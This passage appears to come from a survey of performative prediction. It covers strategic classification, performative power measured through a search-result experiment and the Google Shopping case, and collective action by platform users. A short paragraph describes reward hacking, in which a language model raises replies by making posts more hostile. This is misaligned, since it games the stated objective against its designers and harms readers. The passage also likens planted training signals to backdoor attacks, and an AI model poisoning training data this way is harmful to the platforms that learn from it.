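The assumption that people know the classifier and respond perfectly to it is an example of the microfoundations discussed in section one. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) identified three problems with this assumption.

The standard model of strategic behavior predicts patterns that are often absent from real data. With a cutoff of 1.1, every applicant with a true score between 0.6 and 1 should report exactly 1.1, and nobody should report anything between 0.6 and 1.1. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for such gaps in earlier studies. In 2003, American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but the distribution of scores shows no jump there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to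 the next half star, although restaurants have a motive to post fake reviews. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted the marks, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

A field experiment in Kenya gives more direct evidence. Participants earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. When the researchers showed them the app's formula, they tended to change their behaviour in ways that made this guess more likely, but by widely varying amounts. Without the formula, many did not change their behaviour in ways that helped.

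A second difficulty is that no stable classifier exists if a random fraction of applicants never game the system. Suppose 10% of applicants always report their true scores. With a cutoff of 1.1, the firm rejects all of them, including the qualified ones between 0.6 and 1, and it sees no other applicants in that range. Judging by its data, the firm could lower the cutoff to 0.6 and admit more qualified people without admitting more unqualified ones. Once it does, the other 90% begin to game the new cutoff, and the firm has to raise it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that retraining oscillates in this way however small the honest fraction is.

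Their last objection is that, for classifiers based on a single score, assuming perfect rationality leads to the highest optimal cutoff and so to the greatest social burden. The comparison covers all models of behaviour in which nobody goes to more trouble than approval is worth and a lower cutoff never makes anyone's outcome worse. The assumption can also hurt the firm if it is wrong. In the loan example, a cutoff of 1.1 would reject every applicant if nobody actually gamed the score.

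### Noisy responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that each person responds rationally to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with normally distributed errors. If the earlier applicant with a true score of 0.8 believes the cutoff is 1.0, she pays 0.4 and gets rejected. If she believes it is 1.2, she pays 0.8 and gets approved. If she believes it is 1.35, she doesn't try, because it would cost her 1.1.

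Across a population, these errors smooth out the jumps. Classifiers that are at least locally stable then exist even when some applicants are honest. In the setting with one score and a linear cost, the optimal cutoff also imposes a strictly lower burden. A firm could estimate the size of the errors without deploying a new classifier, by surveying people about how they think the classifier works.

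The evidence that people respond imperfectly is stronger than the evidence for this particular model of how they do so. The comparison of burdens is also incomplete, because social burden measures what a qualified person would have to spend to be approved, not what people actually spend. It therefore omits the 0.4 that the applicant wasted by aiming too low.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see connecting assumptions about individuals with a risk that depends on the whole population as a major open challenge. Podimata's 2025 review, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, suggests that researchers had still not settled the question. It reports that the vast majority of the literature assumes people respond perfectly, and that no model of partly informed people has become standard. Podimata also stresses that some responses are real improvements. An applicant who changes schools to get a better class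 rank is gaming the admissions system, but one who studies harder becomes a better candidate. A university that raises its cutoff to offset both responses treats the two applicants alike.

### How wrong can a model of the response be?

A simplified model may still be better than none. Miller and colleagues studied the case in which deployment shifts the data by an amount proportional to θ. Engineers deploy a set of random models, estimate the shift by linear regression, and then compute the optimum as if the estimate were exact. This takes about d/Δ samples when the data have about as many dimensions as the model, compared with d²/Δ² without the assumption of linearity. In a simulation of credit scoring, the method needed a few thousand samples, while a search without a model had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants did respond linearly, so the experiment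 did not test what happens when the assumption is false.

Lin and Zrnic (2023) analysed that case in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*. According to the survey, they showed that the excess risk is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from error in the assumed model, which more data cannot reduce. The second is sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data, compared with 4,000 times as much in the bandit example. With limited data, a moderately wrong model therefore does better than a search that assumes almost nothing, although the search eventually does better given enough data.

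*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds a bound on the distance between the model chosen in this way and the true optimum. The distance vanishes if the true response belongs to the assumed family. In practice, a firm has to know roughly how wrong its assumptions are before it can use either result.

### Learning the effect of predictions from past data

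Institutions may instead be able to learn from their records how people respond to predictions. This is easier under outcome performativity, where predictions change outcomes but not features. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model to estimate the outcome from a person's features and the prediction that person received. If this model captures the true causal effect of predictions on outcomes, an institution can use it to evaluate a new predictor before deployment.

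The effect of predictions is hard to learn from data because a prediction is normally a fixed function of the features. Suppose that the school in the exam example has always used the stable model. Pupils with good grades had a predicted pass rate of 63.3%, and 63.3% of them passed. Perhaps grades alone explain this, and predictions have no effect. Or perhaps 60% would have passed after a neutral prediction of 50%, and the higher prediction added 3.3 points. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But if a new model predicted 70% for these pupils, their pass rate would stay at 63.3% under the first explanation and rise to 65% under the second.

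Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records can reveal the effect:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so similar people received different ones.
- The predictor is more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes, so its predictions vary in ways that this relationship can't explain.
- The predictions take only a few values. Outcomes that depend smoothly on the features should then jump where the prediction jumps.

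All three require the institution to have recorded its predictions. A predictor that is both deterministic and continuous generally hides its own effect.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues used this method in 2023 to test for performativity in a large evaluation of Wisconsin's early warning system for high school dropout. Such a system should give high risk scores to students who are likely to drop out. Those scores should also lead the school to step in and make dropping out less likely, so a system that works well can look inaccurate.

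Gaps in Wisconsin's records would make any such test hard to interpret. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without telling schools how to act on the scores, and did not systematically record what the schools did. If high scores had no effect, the schools' help may have failed, or they may have given none.

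*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that, in general, analysts cannot estimate the effect of deploying or retraining a warning system without a randomized experiment or further measurements that account for how the system changes outcomes. In a school, a record of the help each pupil received might provide those measurements. The paper also describes how retraining can undo a system's success. If the system protects the people it flags, the new data make those people look safe, so a retrained model stops flagging them and the bad outcomes return.

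Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call for more versatile tests of performativity, and cite Cheng and colleagues (2024), who use control theory to estimate performativity from users' repeated interactions with a platform. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, offer practitioners a matrix for judging how strong a model's effect is likely to be and how much damage it could do. The matrix may help a hospital decide which models need close attention, but it doesn't replace a causal estimate.

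### Choosing what to optimize

An institution that knows how outcomes respond to its predictions still has to choose a goal. Suppose each pupil's chance of passing depends on the prediction made for that pupil, with the same strength as before. A school that wants the smallest squared error will predict 70% for pupils with good grades and 30% for the others. A school that only wants more pupils to pass will predict 100% for everyone, which raises the pass rates to 72.5% and 52.5%. These predictions would be far too high, and the gain would last only as long as teachers believed them.

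*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) showed that one model can serve both schools. Its "performative omnipredictor" estimates the outcome for each combination of features and prediction. An institution can use these estimates to work out a decision rule for any loss in a chosen set, and the rule will do about as well as the best one in a given comparison class. The size of the omnipredictor depends on the complexity of the losses and the comparison rules, however complicated the true process is. But the learning algorithm requires randomly assigned past decisions, which for a dropout system could mean withholding help from pupils who need it.

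A model's accuracy can conceal harm if nobody chooses the objective carefully. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts death. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction.

In lending, the harm may appear only later. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Liu and colleagues (2018) on delayed impact. A default costs the lender money and also leaves the borrower worse off. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then loses 10 points on average. A fairness rule that leads a bank to approve more such borrowers from a disadvantaged group would lower that group's average score. Liu and colleagues found that standard fairness rules may leave such a group no better off in the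 long run than lending without them would.

Language models raise a similar problem when they act on feedback from the world. The survey cites Pan and colleagues (2024) on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, a model that rewrites social media posts to attract more replies might make them more hostile. Tests of accuracy on a fixed dataset would not detect this, because people reply only after the model publishes a post.

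## Since 2022: measuring platforms' power and users' collective leverage

Morgenstern observed in 1928 that a forecast affects events more when it comes from a monopolist than when it is one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply this to digital platforms. If millions of drivers rely on one navigation service, its predictions affect traffic. If a competitor wins half of those drivers, each service has less effect, and the best prediction for each may change. The strength of performativity is therefore evidence of the predictor's power.

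### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this idea into a measure. An investigator chooses a group of participants U, the data z(u) of interest about each participant, a distance between data points, and a set F of actions open to the firm, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm. Let z_f(u) be the participant's data if the firm takes action f. The firm's performative power is

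P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over all participants. In words, P is the largest average change in participants' data that the firm can cause through the chosen actions.

Suppose a navigation service has 1,000 users, and the investigator wants to know which of them drive through a certain village. If the most disruptive change to the service's predictions would change whether 300 of them do, P is 0.3. P is still 0.3 if 150 of those drivers leave the village road and the other 150 start using it, because the measure counts each person's change, not the change in total traffic.

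Older measures of market power fit platforms poorly. The Lerner index compares a firm's price with its marginal cost, but many platforms charge users nothing. Market share counts an abandoned account the same as an active one. Performative power can be measured without prices or a definition of the market, but the result depends heavily on which actions, participants and data the investigator picks. Hardt and colleagues leave open how to make those choices in a given market.

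They also proved that performative power limits what a firm can gain from steering. Let θ* be the model that best fits the data from some past deployment, and θₒ the performatively optimal model. Then

PR(θ*) ≤ PR(θₒ) + 4LP

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Every dataset the firm can bring about is within P of the current one, so any two are at most 2P apart, and moving between them changes a model's loss by at most 2LP. The proof makes this move twice: from θ*'s own data to the old data, where θ* has the lowest loss of all models, and from the old data to θₒ's own data.

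The bound can be very loose. In the exam example, suppose the school uses the stable model (θ = 0.133) and could choose any θ from 0 to 0.5. Its most drastic option would change about 9% of exam results, so P is 0.092. With L = 1, the bound allows a gain of 0.37, but the optimal model lowers the loss by only 0.002. The bound is most useful to an investigator when P is close to zero, because a firm with so little power can do little better than fit the data it has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price.

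### Monopoly and competition

Hardt and colleagues studied a market in which each person follows one of C firms at random, while every firm tries to predict the whole population. Suppose C companies sell exam predictions about the same pupils, and each pupil's teachers follow one company. If every company minimizes its own loss, taking the others' models as given, they all settle on

θ = 0.1/(0.75 − 0.25/C)

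A single company chooses the optimal model, 0.2. Two companies choose 0.16 and ten choose 0.138. As the number of companies grows, their choice approaches the stable model, 0.133, because each company has too little influence to make steering worthwhile. If the companies colluded, they would choose 0.2 again.

Other results use strategic classification. In the earlier loan example, no applicant will raise a score by more than 0.5, because approval is worth 1 and each point costs 2. Suppose applicants currently report their true scores. A monopoly bank with a single cutoff can make at most half of them raise their scores, by 0.25 on average, so P is 0.125. If the bank can set a personal cutoff for each applicant, it can make everyone raise their score by the full 0.5, and P rises to 0.5. If another lender makes an offer worth 0.6, the bank's approval is worth only 0.4 more than the alternative,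 so P falls to 0.02 with a single cutoff and 0.2 with personal cutoffs.

Direct competition can remove this power. Suppose two identical lenders compete for applicants, who go to whichever has the lower cutoff. Each lender lowers its cutoff until a further cut would lose money. If one then raises its cutoff, applicants move to the rival and report the same scores as before, so P is zero. Hardt and colleagues proved this only for classifiers based on a single score, at equilibrium, and for services that are perfect substitutes. The two exam companies keep some influence because the teachers do not switch, which suggests that how readily people leave a firm may matter more than how many competitors it has.

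Hardt and colleagues suggest using performative power to flag markets for further investigation, because high performative power does not prove harm. For example, a search engine that could send most visitors to better websites would have high performative power.

### An experiment on search results

Because P is a maximum over actions, the effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. One convenient action is swapping the first two results on a page. If this swap lowers the average probability that a user clicks the original top result by β, and the platform could make the swap for everyone, then P ≥ β.

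An experiment swaps results for some users at a time, whereas P describes an action that reaches all of them. The bound therefore requires that users do not affect one another. For example, if a restaurant app moves restaurant B to the top for one diner, she may go there, but doing the same for everyone could fill B and send many diners back to A. The experiment would then overstate the app's power. The assumption is more plausible for web searches, since people rarely see each other's clicks.

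*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect with a browser extension that rearranged search pages on participants' own screens, without Google's help. For each search, the extension randomly selected the normal page or one of six alternatives, which swapped two of the first three results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or did both. This took about 40 milliseconds. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

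Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people took part. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case knowing about the study affected their behaviour, and removed pages that the extension could not read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Loss of clicks for the first result | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with the second result | 44% | All |
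| Swap with the third result | 63% | All |
| Add shopping box | 23% | With shopping box |
| Add ads and box | 44% | With shopping box |
| Swap with second, add box | 53% | With shopping box |
| Swap with second, add ads and box | 66% | With shopping box |

In the first row, the probability of a click fell from 43% to 24%, so Google's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.19. The swap with the third result raises the bound to 0.27. The extension could only hide or reorder material, so the estimated effect of "adding" a box comes from comparing pages where the box was visible with pages where the extension hid it.

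The participants were a convenience sample, recruited personally or by email. The European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a demotion of two places, which makes the result for reordering more credible. The figures for shopping boxes are less certain, because only 3.2% of the recorded events involved one, and those were split among several arrangements.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine judged its ranking by clicks alone, its data would therefore support several different orders. Google's original top result still got more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there, so the ranking also reflects relevance.

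### The Google Shopping calculation

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had demoted rival services in its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's General Court dismissed Google's challenge in 2021, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

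The survey uses the experiment to estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

| Factor | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Share of the site's traffic that comes from Google | Supposed, with support from the Commission's decision |
| 0.7 | Share of that traffic arriving while the site is in the top two results | Supposed |
| 0.8 | Reduction to allow for a smaller effect in second place | Supposed |
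| 0.66 | Share of clicks that the first result loses | Measured |

The first factor is close to a figure in the Commission's 2017 decision, which found that up to 82% of traffic to comparison shopping services in the European Economic Area came through Google. The survey dates this figure to 2012 and the experiment paper to 2022, but 2022 must be a slip because it is later than the decision.

The survey also attributes the 66% to "consistent down ranking", but that figure combines the effects of demotion by one place, ads and shopping boxes. With the one-place swap alone, the 30% estimate falls to about 20%. With the swap to third place it is 28%, so the original estimate is reasonable for the kind of demotion at issue in the case. The third factor also looks cautious, since the second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place, nearly as much as the first result's 44%. But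 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the 30% a conservative lower bound, which is too strong for a product of three assumed factors. If only half of Google's referrals arrived while the site was in the top two, the estimate would be 21%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see a similar question in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint against Amazon. The commission alleges that Amazon deliberately steers shoppers away from offers outside its "Buy Box", the panel with the main purchase button.

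The European Commission decided the Google case five years before the definition of performative power appeared, so it relied on other evidence. Carovano works for the Italian Competition Authority, but the experiment paper states that his opinions are not necessarily the authority's. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how performative power would fit into existing law.

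### Collective action by users

Platforms learn from their users' data, which gives users some influence over the platforms. One person's data rarely change a model trained on millions of examples, but a coordinated group may be able to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention research on strategies to get underrepresented musicians more exposure on streaming services and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

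Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, proposed a general model. A fraction α of the population joins a collective. Its members add a signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attach a label they want the platform to associate with it, such as "high quality". The collective succeeds on an item if the trained classifier gives that item the desired label once it carries the signal. If a fraction ξ of ordinary data already contains the signal, the success rate is at least

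S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)ξ

The bound assumes that the firm knows the data distribution exactly and uses the best classifier for it, which gives each item the most common label among items with the same features. This classifier can choose a label other than the collective's only where outsiders' items match or outnumber those of the collective. Outsiders' items with the signal make up at most (1 − α)ξ of all data, while the collective's make up α, so outsiders can prevail in at most a fraction (1 − α)ξ/α of cases.

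The rarity of a collective's signal matters as much as the number of its members. A collective of 1% of users whose signal appears in 0.1% of other data succeeds at least 90.1% of the time, since 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901. If the signal appears in 1% of other data, the guarantee falls to 1%.

When members cannot change labels, those whose items already have the desired label can add the signal while the others do nothing. This works less well when the label is uncommon. If every kind of item has a 10% chance of having that label, the collective must be roughly ten times as large for the same guarantee.

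Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with ten IT skills. The collective achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 résumés when it could change both text and labels, and a few hundred when it could change only the text. Where it inserted its token hardly mattered, as long as the token appeared nowhere else in the résumés. Better-trained models were easier to influence, as the theory predicts.

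This is strong evidence that small groups can influence a platform that does not check its data for manipulation. But the strategy closely resembles what security researchers call a backdoor attack, and a real platform might search for suspicious patterns and remove them, whereas the firm in this model takes no countermeasures.

### What members would earn

A change in predictions benefits the collective only if it changes outcomes. The survey adds a new result on this point. Let the revenue from an offering X be

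Y = h(X) + βf(X) + Z

where h(X) is revenue without promotion, f(X) is 1 if the platform promotes the offering and 0 otherwise, β is the value of promotion, and Z is random noise with an average of zero. Suppose the signal does not affect h. Members then earn h(X) on average, plus β in the fraction S(α) of cases where the signal wins promotion:

E[Y | member] − E[h(X)] = S(α)β

The survey uses "≥", although its proof gives equality. If ξ is at most α/2, then S(α) is at least 1/2, and the survey concludes that the collective's revenue increases by at least β/2.

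That conclusion depends on the comparison. E[h(X)] is revenue with no promotion at all, but the platform may have promoted some members' offerings before they organized. If it promoted a fraction q of them, the increase over their earlier revenue is

(S(α) − q)β

If promotion is worth €100 and S(α) is 0.901, the survey's formula gives a gain of €90.10 per offering. But if the platform had already promoted 30% of the offerings, the actual gain is €60.10, and if it had promoted 95%, members would lose €4.90. Collective action can therefore most help people whose work the platform has rarely promoted.

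The result also assumes that members are a random sample of the population, whereas a collective of struggling musicians would start from lower revenue than average. It also assumes that β stays fixed, which is unlikely if the platform has only a few places on its front page and many members compete for them. The link to performative power still holds despite these objections, because a collective has more to gain by influencing a platform's promotion when that promotion has a larger effect on revenue.

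### Outsmarting others and acting together

In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) found that users who act without organizing gain no lasting advantage by anticipating what others will do. For example, a job applicant who expects everyone to copy the same keywords into their résumés might choose different ones, anticipating that the popular keywords will lose their value.

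In their model, a level-1 thinker responds to the current classifier, a level-2 thinker responds to the classifier that would result if everyone else were at level 1, and so on. Under the conditions of the retraining theorem, deeper thinking speeds up convergence. If each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by 0.25 when everyone is at level 1, it multiplies it by 0.0625 when everyone is at level 2. But both cases lead to the same stable model and the same benefit to users.

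Users can do better by coordinating because together they change what the model learns. Suppose a platform estimates hourly rates from the rates that freelancers report, and its model predicts €20 for a job. One freelancer who reports €25 barely affects the prediction, but if all of them do, the model predicts €25. This assumes that everyone joins and that a false report has no downside for them.

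How much users gain by coordinating depends on how their aims relate to the platform's. Zhu and colleagues proved that coordination brings no benefit when users want exactly what the platform wants, because acting individually already serves them best. It also brings none when their interests are directly opposed, because what users lose by steering the model cancels what they gain. The freelancers benefit because they and the platform both care about the predictions but want different things from them. Larger collectives do not always gain more per member, although broader participation makes retraining more stable.

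A real collective also has to plan with limited data and may have rivals. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) replaces the known distribution of the 2023 model with finite samples and gives success bounds that hold with a chosen probability. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups acting on one classifier. It measures overall success by the result of the least successful group and by an average weighted by group size. If two groups plant the same signal with opposite labels, the best classifier will predict the larger group's label when it sees that signal.

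*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) combines the two extensions. For one collective, its calculated bounds for planting a signal match the earlier single-collective figures to within 0.002, except at a few points where the bound jumps.

### Performativity as a standard of evaluation

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose that people who design and evaluate predictive systems should consider performativity alongside accuracy and computational efficiency. Unlike greater accuracy, greater performativity can be good or bad depending on the system. A dropout warning system should change outcomes, whereas a competition authority may worry about a search engine that can redirect a third of a rival's visitors. An evaluator would have to ask how strongly a system affects people and whether they would want that effect.

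Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave open how performative power changes when firms merge, acquire one another or share owners, and when a new competitor enters the market. The 2022 paper offers a starting point, since colluding firms in its model have as much power as a monopoly. But the model assumes that people divide evenly among identical firms, which real mergers rarely involve.

The incentives to join a collective are another open problem, one that economists have studied in its general form since Mancur Olson's work in 1965. In the 2023 model, anyone who uses the signal benefits from the classifier's response to it, whether or not they helped to plant it. A musician who learns of a watermark could wait until the platform has trained its model and then add the watermark to new songs. If too many people wait, the collective never becomes large enough to succeed.
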